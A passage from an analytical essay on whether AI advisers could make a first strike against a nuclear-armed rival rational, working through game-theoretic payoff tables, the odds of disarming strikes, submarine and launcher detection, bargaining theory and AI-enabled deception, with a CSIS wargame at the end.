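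Powell identifies four general conditions that together guarantee stability, and concludes that the usual reasoning focuses too narrowly on first-strike advantages. According to the survey *International Relations Applications of Game Theory*, his result belongs to games of complete information, so it doesn't resolve the problem of private doubts that Chassang and Padró i Miquel raise. It also starts with two superpowers. In Powell's chapter *Stability and the lack of control* (published online in 2009), a crisis among several superpowers is completely stable if the threshold for striking is high enough, which means above 2/3 for three superpowers and above 3/4 for four. A threshold that falls short removes the guarantee of stability but doesn't make war likely. If China now counts as a third nuclear superpower, the table's threshold at q = 0.5 would just fall short, because it is exactly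 2/3.

In other models too, the structure of the game matters as much as the players' skill. Bracken and Shubik (1993) solved two extended versions of an escalation model and found that the solution could switch from waiting to preemption, depending on each side's available moves and the values assigned to the outcomes. In *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), one side's aggression encourages the other's only if the losses from conflict are small and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, each side becomes more cautious when it expects the other to be aggressive. Nuclear war would cause enormous losses, so the expectation of aggression should often make nuclear powers more cautious, unless a disarming strike looks likely to work.

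### Root's models of the race to AGI

A recent RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), comes closer to the worry about AI. It models the race to AGI as a series of games between the United States and China.

Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma played once. Cooperation by both countries would produce the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both do. This is the same kind of game as the table above 5/6. The conclusion follows directly from the payoffs, so the assumption to question is that a country does better by sabotaging a rival that cooperates. If it does not, there may be two equilibria, and mutual sabotage is no longer inevitable. Sabotage may also fall well short of war, so even a sound argument for it would not be an argument for a military first strike.

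Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising military technologies that might come with an AGI breakthrough. These make competition more intense, because a country that expects its rival to gain such a weapon has more to lose by holding back.

In the next model in Root's sequence, the countries play repeatedly, and this makes the rivalry worse. Repetition often helps cooperation, because each player can punish a betrayal in a later round, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel compare ordinary deterrence to this kind of punishment. Repetition could worsen the rivalry if, for example, a breakthrough might settle the contest for good, because a country that expects no later rounds has no reason to fear punishment in them.

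Root next allows preemptive strikes, which further increase instability. Every addition up to this point strengthens the reasons to compete. The last model instead adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AGI, its spread to other actors, or systems that do not do what their makers intend. These dangers could make it worthwhile for the two countries to cooperate on preventing the technology's spread.

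A small example with invented numbers shows how a shared danger can change the game. Suppose each country gets a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Sabotage is then each country's best choice whatever the other does. Now suppose any sabotage speeds up a reckless race and lowers each country's payoff by 2. A lone saboteur now gets only 2, which is less than the 3 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual sabotage is still an equilibrium too, because each country gets −1 and would get −2 if it alone switched to cooperating. The shared danger therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, which is also the position of the states in the table below 5/6.

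The political scientist Robert Jervis used a game of this form, usually called the stag hunt, to explain why states arm against each other when both would rather not. *International Relations Applications of Game Theory* notes that most game theorists had dismissed the game as trivial because one equilibrium is ideal for both players. Some later argued that even the ideal outcome might not sustain itself. The table supports the earlier point about promises. At q = 0.5, even a state that intends to strike wants its rival to wait, because it then gets −40 instead of −100.

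### Why skill at poker does not carry over

AI has reached superhuman play in games such as two-player poker and Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. These are zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses, so success in them doesn't show that AI has mastered strategy under uncertainty in general. *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches* recounts von Neumann's 1928 proof that every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium. If a game has several equilibria, they are all worth the same to a given player, and it doesn't matter which one the opponent has in mind. A poker program that plays an equilibrium strategy and takes each seat equally often will at least break even in the long run against any opponent.

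Both sides can lose a war between great powers, so it is not a zero-sum game. Schelling thought that pure conflict would arise only in a war of extermination, and that in other conflicts winning meant doing well by one's own standards rather than doing better than the adversary. Even people who work on defence can miss this. In the preface to the 1980 edition of his book, Schelling recalled that John Strachey, a former British defence minister who was writing about disarmament, told him he hadn't understood until he read the book that a conflict could be anything but zero-sum at its core.

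A battle may be closer to a zero-sum game like poker than a war is. In 1954 O. G. Haywood analysed two battles of the Second World War and concluded that the commanders had chosen the strategies that zero-sum theory recommends. But their governments had already decided to fight, and the losses shared by both sides matter most in the decision to start a war.

An adviser that applied the methods of poker to the payoff table could give terrible advice. A cautious poker player looks for the strategy with the best guaranteed result. In the table, the worst outcome for a state that strikes is −100, and the worst for one that waits is −120. An adviser that compared only these two outcomes would recommend striking at every value of q, even when the strike had no chance of disarming the rival. If both states followed this advice, they would give up a peace worth 0 to improve their worst case from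 −120 to −100.

Scoring each outcome by the difference between the two sides' payoffs would be just as bad. Peace and mutual attack would both score 0, since the two sides' payoffs are equal in each. At q = 0.5, striking a waiting rival would score 80 and waiting under attack −80, so striking would be best whatever the rival did, as it would be at every other value of q. If a machine recommends attack, its users should therefore check whether somebody has set it to maximise the state's lead over its rival.

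Learning by self-play, the method behind many game-playing programs, doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose two copies of a program begin by striking at random half the time, and each gradually does more of whatever would have scored better against the other. At q = 0.5, striking is worth −70 on average and waiting −60, so both learn to wait. At q = 0.8, striking is worth −52 and waiting −60, so both learn to strike, although peace is also an equilibrium. The switch comes at q = 2/3, the same point at which private doubts began to rule out peace. If the copies had begun by striking only one time in ten, they would have learned to wait even at q = 0.8. Once both have learned to strike, neither can do better by changing alone, so more training of the same kind won't change what they do.

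## Estimate whether a first strike would disarm the rival

The payoff table doesn't show how large q, the chance of disarming a waiting rival, could be. The result depends more on q than on anything else in the table, and peace stops being an equilibrium if q is above 5/6. Anyone who recommends attacking a nuclear-armed rival should be able to say how large q is and how they know.

Deterrence theorists answer most arguments for striking first by asking what forces would survive. Those forces deter an attacker whatever its motives and however well it reasons, even without a treaty or trust. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made this argument in *Foreign Affairs* in response to fears about AI. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, they explained that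 a state could stop a rival from retaliating by destroying its weapons, disabling the networks that carry its orders, or shooting down the missiles it has left. They doubt that AI will make any of these methods reliable enough, at least while AI advances at a pace that rivals can match.

### The arithmetic of surviving weapons

Suppose the rival has 100 weapons, and a strike has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five weapons survive, and the chance that none does is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent, even though a briefer might call the strike 95 per cent effective. At 99 per cent per weapon, one survives on average, and the chance that none does rises to 37 per cent. Raising that chance, q, to 5/6 requires about 99.8 per cent per weapon, or roughly one miss in 550.

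Even that standard is lenient, because the table makes failure (−100) only five times as bad as success (20) is good. If the payoff for failure were −1,000 because of retaliation, q would have to exceed 98 per cent for striking a waiting rival to be better than peace, and the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.98 per cent against each weapon.

The rival can also lower the attacker's chance of disarming it by building more weapons. If it goes from 100 weapons to 200, a chance of 5/6 (about 83 per cent) falls to 69 per cent, even though the attacker is as accurate as before. *Statement for the Record* (Erickson, 2026) calls China's arsenal the fastest growing in the world.

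The difficulty of the attacker's task, however, depends on how many separate targets it has to destroy rather than how many warheads, because one missile or submarine can carry several warheads. If the rival has four missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, it has an 81 per cent chance of destroying all four. Those odds are much better than 0.6 per cent, but a miss is also much worse, because a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

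### Failures that happen together

The calculation for 100 weapons assumed that each one survives or is destroyed independently of the others. In practice, a single mistake by the attacker could save many of them. For example, the rival may have a kind of decoy that the attacker hasn't noticed, or a fault may affect every copy of the attacker's software.

Failures that share a cause can make a strike much more likely to disarm the rival, even if the average number of surviving weapons stays the same. If the strike still has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, but every failure has the same cause, it destroys either all of them or none. The average number of survivors is still five, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 per cent, when failures are independent, to 95 per cent. The chance of destroying any single weapon is the same in both cases, so an adviser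 given only that figure could not tell them apart.

The table gives striking a payoff of 14 at q = 0.95, which would favor attack, but that payoff counts every failure as −100. Here a failure leaves the rival with all 100 weapons. If that outcome is worth −400, striking is worth −1 and peace is better again.

Shared failures also limit how much accuracy helps. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival has a countermeasure the attacker doesn't know about, q can't exceed 80 per cent, however good the missiles are.

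No peacetime test could settle these numbers. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a strike would destroy a given weapon often enough to reach 5/6, the attacker would need about 1,600 trials without a failure. To be realistic, the trials would have to target the rival's own forces while they were trying to hide. Separate trials also reveal little about shared failures, which may appear only when the whole plan runs at once. As Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, nobody can rehearse an attack on every submarine, and a trial cyberattack on a rival's real command network might look like the start of a war. Simulations help, but their accuracy is limited by what their builders know about systems that the rival keeps secret.

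Lalwani asks what a president would do if an aide told him that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would probably have some doubt. If the AI adviser reports a 95 per cent chance of success, and the president sees a 15 per cent chance that it is wrong about the rival in a way that would ruin the strike, q falls to 81 per cent, which is below the threshold.

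### The mobile-launcher case of 2018

RAND held three workshops for nuclear and AI specialists in 2017, in an early attempt to work out how AI would change these odds. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports the discussions, with missile launchers that move by road or rail as the main example. An attacker that can't track these launchers has to bombard the whole area where they might be, which is practical only if it can narrow that area down. AI could help by sorting surveillance data faster than human analysts can.

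The specialists disagreed about whether AI could track and target a rival's retaliatory forces. A group made up mostly of nuclear experts concluded that it could. A group that included a prominent AI researcher doubted it, because most machine-learning systems can be fooled and the hiding side would learn how to fool them.

In RAND's modelling, a launcher could drive away while the weapon aimed at it was still in flight, a problem that better image recognition doesn't solve. An attacker would therefore need forces based very close to the launchers, and its opportunities to strike would last only minutes. The rival would notice those forces arriving and might decide that it had to use its missiles or lose them. Geist and Lohn saw some hope in this, because the two sides could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance away and check that both had complied.

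Parts of the paper are out of date. It called the necessary image and signal processing forbiddingly difficult, but Winter-Levy now describes this kind of pattern-spotting as a proven use of AI. However, the launcher can still drive away, and the argument about forces near the rival's territory doesn't depend on how good AI was in 2018.

### Whether AI could find the submarines

Missile submarines are harder to find than trucks. The search covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and background noise drowns out the little sound a modern submarine makes. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. Some hope, and others fear, that AI could track them reliably by combining faint traces from thousands of sensors.

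The most detailed recent assessment, Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), examined technologies that people expect to expose submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. Only one improved detection, the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens for the sounds a submarine makes. Sanchez judged that improvement incremental and thought a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) also concludes that, for now, physics keeps the seas far from transparent. Underwater drones might follow a submarine once something else had found it, but Bruce Jones of Brookings says in O'Connor (2026), *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, that physics limits their range, speed and communication.

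Navies are nonetheless investing in detection. The US Navy tested AI-powered sonar during a multinational exercise in the Pacific, according to *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026). China is building a network of sensors from the seabed to space, which could make it harder for American and allied submarines to hide in the western Pacific, according to *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer). Both projects could make some waters more dangerous for submarines, but neither shows that a navy could follow every missile submarine at once, which is far harder.

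From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy says the tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, thinks the Americans could track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s. On either account, submarines can become easier to find for a decade or two, but some Soviet submarines would have escaped a first strike.

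Sanchez's forecast would be less reassuring if AI sped up research. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and the newest American missile submarines would face sensors that their designers had not expected in the boats' lifetime. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and stress that such a large speedup is very uncertain. Still, their example shows that a forecast for "the coming decades" may not hold for that long.

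### The case that a large AI lead could do it

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the fullest case that AI could make a disarming strike possible. Pimpale accepts that an attacker would have to destroy the rival's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, prevent it from launching on warning, stop any surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons, all at once. But Pimpale thinks cost has protected deterrence more than physical limits have, and that AI could cut that cost by automating most of the engineering.

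The argument depends on how much each side must spend to offset the other's latest purchase. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins the race. The side building interceptors would win if AI cut their cost to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million. Pimpale thinks savings of about this size could arrive by the mid-2030s. The longer review estimates that a country with a big enough lead in AI would then need two to five years to build what it required, and that only the United States or China could try.

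Missile defence matters most here, because it can stop weapons that survive the strike. If each of 100 weapons has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed in the strike, defences that stop nine in ten of the survivors raise the chance that nothing gets through from 0.6 to 61 per cent. Defences that good are a long way off. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting. Winter-Levy cites talk of spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

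Pimpale is right that a requirement that looks impossible may only be expensive, but the argument is weaker where it assumes that the rival's costs won't change. The rival could respond to interceptors with decoys instead of more $1 million missiles. If a convincing decoy costs $10,000, even a $100,000 interceptor costs ten times as much as the decoy it could be wasted on. The attacker also has to succeed against the submarines, launchers, silos and warning system within the same few minutes. If it had an independent 95 per cent chance of complete success against each, its chance of succeeding against all four would be only 81 per cent.

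### What the rival can do about it

Many of the countermeasures are simple. A state can hang netting over roads, drive its launchers faster, or build decoy launchers. If the attacker can't tell 300 decoys from 100 real launchers, it must hit 400 targets instead of 100. If it has weapons for only half of them, each real launcher has a 50% chance of escaping even if every weapon hits its target. Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that a state could protect its forces without matching its rival's AI.

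AI can also help with hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* recounts that Edward Geist, who co-wrote the 2018 RAND paper, has since argued that AI may work as a "fog of war machine". Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* gives the examples of fake images slipped into a satellite feed and underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. According to the same article, any lead in the contest between hiders and finders is likely to be short-lived and hard to measure at the time. The US Navy is also exploring AI-assisted design for a stealthier attack submarine, but doesn't expect to buy the first one until 2040, according to Shephard's *US Navy weighs “Super Intelligence” role in designing a quieter SSN(X)*.

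According to Pimpale, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, and most countries have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. When a crisis begins, they can send more of both out to hide. The chance of disarming the rival therefore tends to fall just as the fear of being attacked rises, which weakens the argument for striking first out of fear. An adviser that recommends a preemptive attack in a crisis must use this lower chance, because a peacetime estimate would be much too high.

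Adding weapons takes longer but is hard to counter, as the arithmetic of doubling showed. Arsenals are already growing, for reasons that go well beyond AI. According to Perry World House, President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France would enlarge its arsenal to strengthen the security of other European states.

Launch on warning means firing before the incoming weapons land, so it protects even missiles in silos whose locations everyone knows. If the rival has a one-in-four chance of launching its missiles in time, q can't exceed 75 per cent. Launch on warning also raises the risk of war by mistake, because the rival must act on a warning that it can't fully check. In 1983, for example, Soviet early-warning systems falsely signalled an American attack. If the chance of a mistaken launch were 1 per cent each year, the chance of at least one within 30 years would be about 26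 per cent.

Disabling the rival's command network wouldn't necessarily prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed Britain. Russia reportedly keeps a partly automated system for retaliating after such an attack.

Pimpale replies that the side with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could think of the next. That depends on what Winter-Levy describes as a race between how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. It also depends on whether the rival can see the advance. Rivals would see thousands of interceptors going into orbit and would have years to respond, but they might never see a sudden improvement in how the United States analysed intelligence it already had. A hidden breakthrough of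 this kind is the most plausible way for a temporary chance to strike first to appear. The attacker would still have to stake everything on a system it had never tried, and its armed forces would need time to turn the new knowledge into a plan.

### How few survivors are enough to deter

So far a strike has counted as a success only if nothing survives. Nuclear strategists disagree about whether that is the right test. According to the theory of mutual assured destruction, which most academic specialists favour, it hardly matters whether a strike destroys 50 or 90 per cent of a large arsenal, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, answer that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. They also think a state's threats are more believable if it can limit the damage.

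The choice of test changes the sums considerably. Suppose a leader would accept up to two surviving weapons.

| Chance of destroying each of 100 weapons | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that two or fewer survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 98.6% | 1.4 | 24% | 83% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 92% |
| 99.8% | 0.2 | 82% | 99.9% |

The success rate needed to reach 5/6 drops from about 99.8 to 98.6 per cent, which lets the attacker miss nearly eight times as often. If an AI adviser reports that a strike has a 92 per cent chance of "success", its users should ask how many weapons can survive a strike that it counts as successful.

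No calculation can determine how much loss is acceptable. Pimpale suggests that authoritarian governments, and countries already at war, might be more willing to accept the destruction of "a city or two". But losing two cities may still be far worse than peace, even if it is far better than losing 20 cities. A leader who would tolerate two surviving weapons therefore can't still give success a score of 20, as though those weapons did no damage.

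Damage limitation therefore strengthens the argument from fear more than the argument from opportunity. A strike that can never disarm the rival might still reduce the attacker's loss from −100 to −50. Peace, at 0 in the payoff table, would still be much better. But a state that expects to be attacked would need less evidence before striking, because its threshold would fall from 83 to 71 per cent. If the loss were only −10, the threshold would fall to one in three.

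### When the rival only fears a disarming strike

A rival's mistaken belief that a state could disarm it can start a war. Suppose the true value of q is 0.3, so the state does better by waiting, but the rival believes q is 0.9. The rival then expects an attack whatever it does. Its best choice in the table is to strike first, since −100 is better than −120.

Geist and Lohn thought that a system that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that already worked, because it could alarm the rival, and perhaps tempt its owner, without being good enough to succeed. They expected the greatest risk just after AI created a new capability, before either side understood its limits.

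Fear can also change what states do long before anyone builds the weapons. Pimpale expects governments that doubt their deterrents to enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time for decisions, rely more on launch on warning, and perhaps target the AI industries behind the threat. Russia may already have done something similar without AI. Geist and Lohn say that worry about its mobile missiles helped push it back towards large missiles in silos, which it would probably lose unless it launched them during an attack. Such missiles are well suited to a first strike and vulnerable to one, so both sides have more reason to act quickly.

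Uncertainty can also discourage a first strike, because an attacker that can't tell real submarines from fake ones has a reason to hold back. But a state that doubts its own forces would survive an attack has a reason to strike first, and the same advance in AI may create both kinds of doubt at once. Horowitz (2026) argues in the *Texas National Security Review* that the more confidence nuclear states have in their second-strike capability, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that could make a crisis escalate at machine speed. A government that wants its rival to stay calm therefore has an interest in the rival's forces surviving as well as its own, and boasting about an AI "wonder weapon" works against that interest even if the weapon doesn't exist.

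## Test the assumption of near-complete information

An AI adviser that had accurate information about both sides' forces and could predict their choices might find a chance to attack that human staff had missed. It would also be able to predict what terms each side would accept instead of fighting. Political scientists count ignorance of those terms among the main causes of war, so very good information could make war less likely.

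### Why rational states fight at all

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would do better to agree at the start on whatever settlement eventually ends it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops rational states from doing so.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. They have equal odds of winning it in a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 30 to each (half of 100, minus 20), so a peaceful split that gives each at least 30 is at least as good as war for both. These splits, from 30–70 to 70–30, are the bargaining range. The range is 40 points wide because the two states would lose a total of 40 by fighting.

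If each state believes it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, each values war at 55 and will accept no less. Together they demand 110 out of 100, so no deal is possible. Accurate estimates of the two states' chances would add up to 100 per cent. With these costs of war, a deal is possible only if their actual estimates add up to no more than 140 per cent.

Many popular explanations of war fail Fearon's test because they don't explain why the two sides missed a bargain that would have suited them both better. Two examples are that no world government prevents war and that both sides expect to gain from fighting. The two main explanations Fearon accepts are private information that a state has reasons to hide or distort, and the commitment problem, which the argument from decline relies on. He takes less seriously the possibility that the prize can't be divided, because states can usually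 add money or other issues to a deal. In 1898, for example, President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

### What two good advisers would agree on

Two rational people with the same information about an uncertain event should reach the same estimate of its probability, a principle Fearon takes from the economist John Harsanyi. Governments may disagree about who would win because emotion has misled them, because their analysts cope differently with a complicated problem, or because each knows things the other doesn't. Near-perfect reasoning would remove the first two causes, and very good information would shrink the third. In the example, two advisers with both would report even odds, and the bargaining range would reappear.

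This is the strongest reply to the argument for attack because it uses the argument's own premises. The second premise is that an adviser has near-complete knowledge, and the fourth is that the rival has an equally good adviser. If both are true, the two governments should agree about what a war would bring, which removes one of the two main reasons for rational states to fight. An adviser that still recommends attack should be able to explain why no settlement would work. The most plausible explanation is that the rival couldn't be held to one.

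Better information might have changed how Russia dealt with Japan before their war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew far better than the Russians how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. The tsar's government didn't want a war in Asia, but it refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because it thought Japan would have to settle for less.

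In the example's terms, Russia might have put its chances at 95 per cent. It would then have valued war at 75 and offered Japan no more than 25, when Japan expected 30 from fighting. Japan couldn't correct the mistake, because Russia had no reason to believe a boast and proof would have meant revealing how Japan planned to win. If revealing the plan had cut Japan's chances from 50 to 35 per cent, fighting would have been worth only 15 to Japan, and Russia could have offered as little as that.

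A good AI adviser in St Petersburg could have prevented this war by telling the tsar that his offer was too low. An equally good adviser in Tokyo would have made little difference, because the Japanese estimate was already sound. An adviser that only one side has helps only if that side is mistaken, so a government with an excellent adviser still has to consider what its rival believes.

In a chapter for Perry World House, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty does more than capability to make states miscalculate. She imagines governments and companies using AI to run their own crisis simulations under shared standards, which she hopes could lead rivals to at least expect similar consequences from the same move. But a useful simulation would need facts about each side's strength and intentions, and a state would have the same reasons to distort them as Japan had in 1904.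 Kreps recognises that a state betting on a temporary lead may prefer secrecy.

Remaining uncertainty need not lead to war. According to *War Is in the Error Term*, Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### Resolve is harder to observe than forces

Satellite pictures can show a rival's airfields but not its government's willingness to fight. A rival's AI capabilities are partly observable. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that outsiders can estimate the size of a rival's data centres from satellite pictures, but would probably need spies to learn what the systems inside can do.

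Between nuclear powers, resolve matters more than the odds of victory. Suppose war would inflict losses of 500 on each state instead of 20. Even a state that was certain to win would value war at −400 and would rather give up the whole prize than fight. Disagreement about who would win would then not matter, unless one side thought it could avoid most of its losses by disarming the other. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Fearon compares such disputes to auctions, in which each state bids by running a risk of nuclear war and the outcome depends heavily on how much each cares. An adviser would have to predict how much risk a few leaders will accept, which the leaders themselves may not know until they have to decide.

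Asking rivals about their intentions doesn't help much. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but three days earlier the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing, so Berlin learned very little from the warning. Germany's chancellor, meanwhile, pretended to support British mediation, and the British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that a stronger warning was needed.

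States can make their warnings more believable through actions such as mobilising troops or publicly staking their reputation, because a state that didn't intend to fight would be reluctant to take them. These actions also make it harder to back down, so a state may have to run a real risk of war to prove that it is serious.

A little uncertainty about resolve can cause a war even when both sides agree on the odds. In the earlier example, with a prize of 100 and even odds, the state might not know how much its rival would lose in a war. A resolute rival would lose 20, so it would accept no less than 30. A reluctant one would lose 40, so it would accept as little as 10. The state can demand 70, which either kind of rival would accept, or 90, which a resolute rival would fight over. War is worth 30 to the state, so demanding 90 is the better choice if the chance that the rival is resolute is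 below one in three.

At first the state thinks the two kinds are equally likely. It demands 70, and there is no war. Then it gets an AI adviser that can read the rival's resolve, though not perfectly.

| How often the adviser is right | Demand if it reports a reluctant rival | State's average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 70% | 90 | 71 | 15% |
| 80% | 90 | 74 | 10% |
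| 95% | 90 | 78.5 | 2.5% |
| 100% | 90 | 80 | 0 |

An adviser that is right 60 per cent of the time is too unreliable to act on. At 70 per cent, it is just reliable enough for the state to make the larger demand, which raises the chance of war from zero to 15 per cent. The risk then falls as the adviser improves, but it disappears only when the adviser is never wrong. Accepting this risk is rational for the state because its average payoff rises with each row of the table, as the adviser becomes more accurate.

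The difference between near-complete and complete information matters because an adviser that is 95 per cent accurate about a rival's resolve will sometimes recommend a demand the rival will fight over.

Peaceful intentions are as hard to prove as resolve. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies a state that wants to show it would not misuse a decisive advantage in AI. Only that state knows whether it would, and its rival must decide whether to attack before the state gains the advantage. To be credible, a reassurance must be one that an aggressive state would lose too much by copying.

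### How AI can help states deceive

States have long tried to mislead each other about their strength. The Soviet Union is supposed to have flown the same aircraft over a parade more than once so that foreign observers would overcount them. AI should help states detect such tricks, but it also lets them devise better ones.

Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) makes the fullest case that AI will not lift the fog of war. Lin's *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025) contrasts that case with a long record of optimistic forecasts. In 1996, for example, the head of the US Air Force predicted that within the first quarter of the new century, militaries would be able to find, track and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. Geist argues that such forecasts keep failing for reasons that better computers won't remove.

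Some of the information a government collects may be wrong. A sensor may be faulty, or an enemy agent may have planted a report. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory about which sources are unreliable, but the data supporting that theory could be unreliable too. An AI adviser has the same problem, however quickly it reads.

Geist's other reason comes from the theory of computation. If an adviser has 20 reports, each of which might be true or false, there are about a million combinations to consider. With 40 reports, there are about a trillion. Clever methods can rule out most combinations without checking each one, but in the hardest cases the work still grows faster than anyone can add computing power. Lin raises a serious qualification, which is that this result applies to the worst cases, which commanders may seldom meet, and that an approximate answer often takes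 far less work. But approximate methods rely on assumptions about the problem, and a rival that wants to deceive has a strong incentive to find those assumptions and violate them.

Geist's "fog-of-war machines" are meant to do this. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes them as whole systems of deception that might combine AI-generated fake recordings with false signals and misleading radar returns. Their great advantage is the number of fakes they can produce. Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts ten genuine messages a month about a rival's plans, and the rival starts adding 90 fakes. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the fakes and keeps every genuine message will still let nine fakes through, so nearly half of the messages that reach the adviser are false.

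Lin explains that the hiding side also has the advantage of knowing its own systems and being able to test its disguises against simulated attacks, while the attacker has to plan without knowing what disguises it will meet.

An AI adviser cannot learn some facts even when nobody is deceiving it. In his Perry World House chapter, Fearon imagines a general who chooses a line of attack by a private coin toss. No adviser can predict the choice before the toss, because no fact yet exists that would reveal it. Fearon also doubts that any AI could say whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because the answer depends on too many small events that nobody can observe. An adviser could still give a probability, but it would be very hard to tell whether its forecast of an event with no real precedent was better than a human's or badly misleading.

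Geist expects deception to help preserve deterrence, which is persuasive when the deception is about where weapons are. Deception about strength and resolve is less reassuring, because it brings back the conflicting estimates that can remove the bargaining range. A state that wanted to avoid war would do well to hide where its missiles are but let its rival see that it has plenty.

### When accurate knowledge is dangerous

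Knowing where a rival's weapons are is also the clearest case in which accurate information favours attack. If an adviser locates enough launchers to raise the chance of disarming the rival from 0.5 to 0.9, the payoff from striking a waiting rival rises from −40 to 8 in the earlier table. The payoff rises because the adviser has removed uncertainty about where the launchers are, not because it has made a mistake.

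Accurate prediction can also expose bluffs. Many threats deter because the other side isn't sure they are empty. Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute worries that Chinese or North Korean leaders could discount American promises to defend Taiwan or South Korea if they believed AI had given them perfect insight into what Washington would do. He fears that such false confidence could turn a confrontation into a war.

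Suppose a great power promises to defend a small ally, and a challenger thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the promise is real. Attacking the ally is worth 20 to the challenger if the great power stays out and −100 if the great power fights. An attack is worth −16 on average, so the promise deters the challenger. A perfect adviser would tell the challenger whether the promise was real. In 70 per cent of cases it would report that the promise was empty, and the challenger would attack without having to fight the great power.

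The danger of a war between the great powers comes from a slightly imperfect adviser. If the adviser is right nine times in ten, the challenger attacks in 66 per cent of cases. In 3 per cent of all cases, the challenger attacks and discovers too late that the promise was real. Without the adviser, it would never attack.

The great power could respond by leaving its decision partly to chance, as Fearon's general does. A one-in-five chance of fighting would be enough to deter the challenger in this example, even if the challenger's adviser knew the exact figure. But the great power would have to bind itself to obey the result, and it would be strongly tempted to disobey if the result was war.

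### What players did when they knew less about the rival's AI

In early 2023, researchers at CSIS tested how not knowing the extent of a rival's AI use affects a crisis. They randomly assigned 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security to two groups. Everyone played a fictional country, Green State, which had promised to defend a smaller ally against a rival, Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and could retaliate after a first strike. One group received an estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government, while the other knew only that Purple had AI systems there.

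Purple's moves were fixed in advance and grew more violent over three rounds. The game began with a tense dispute between Purple and the ally. In the second round, Purple fired missiles at the ally's bases and killed four Green advisers. In the third, it used conventional weapons to strike Green's own early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber bases.

The two groups behaved alike in most respects. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24, and the groups showed no statistically significant difference in overall strategy or in how forceful their choices were. More than 60 per cent of players in each group combined military measures with diplomacy or other kinds of pressure. The groups also did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack, or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

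The two groups may have tested the rival differently. Players without the estimate used a middling level of pressure, intended to probe what Purple could do, in 60 per cent of their first-round choices, compared with 36 per cent for the informed group. The informed players used the mildest signals more often (ten choices against four) because they expected Purple's systems to notice them.

The groups differed most clearly in the third round, when the uninformed group chose significantly stronger conventional attacks. Its players argued that they had to escalate to end the fighting, and they used force to make up for what they didn't know. The informed players preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out.

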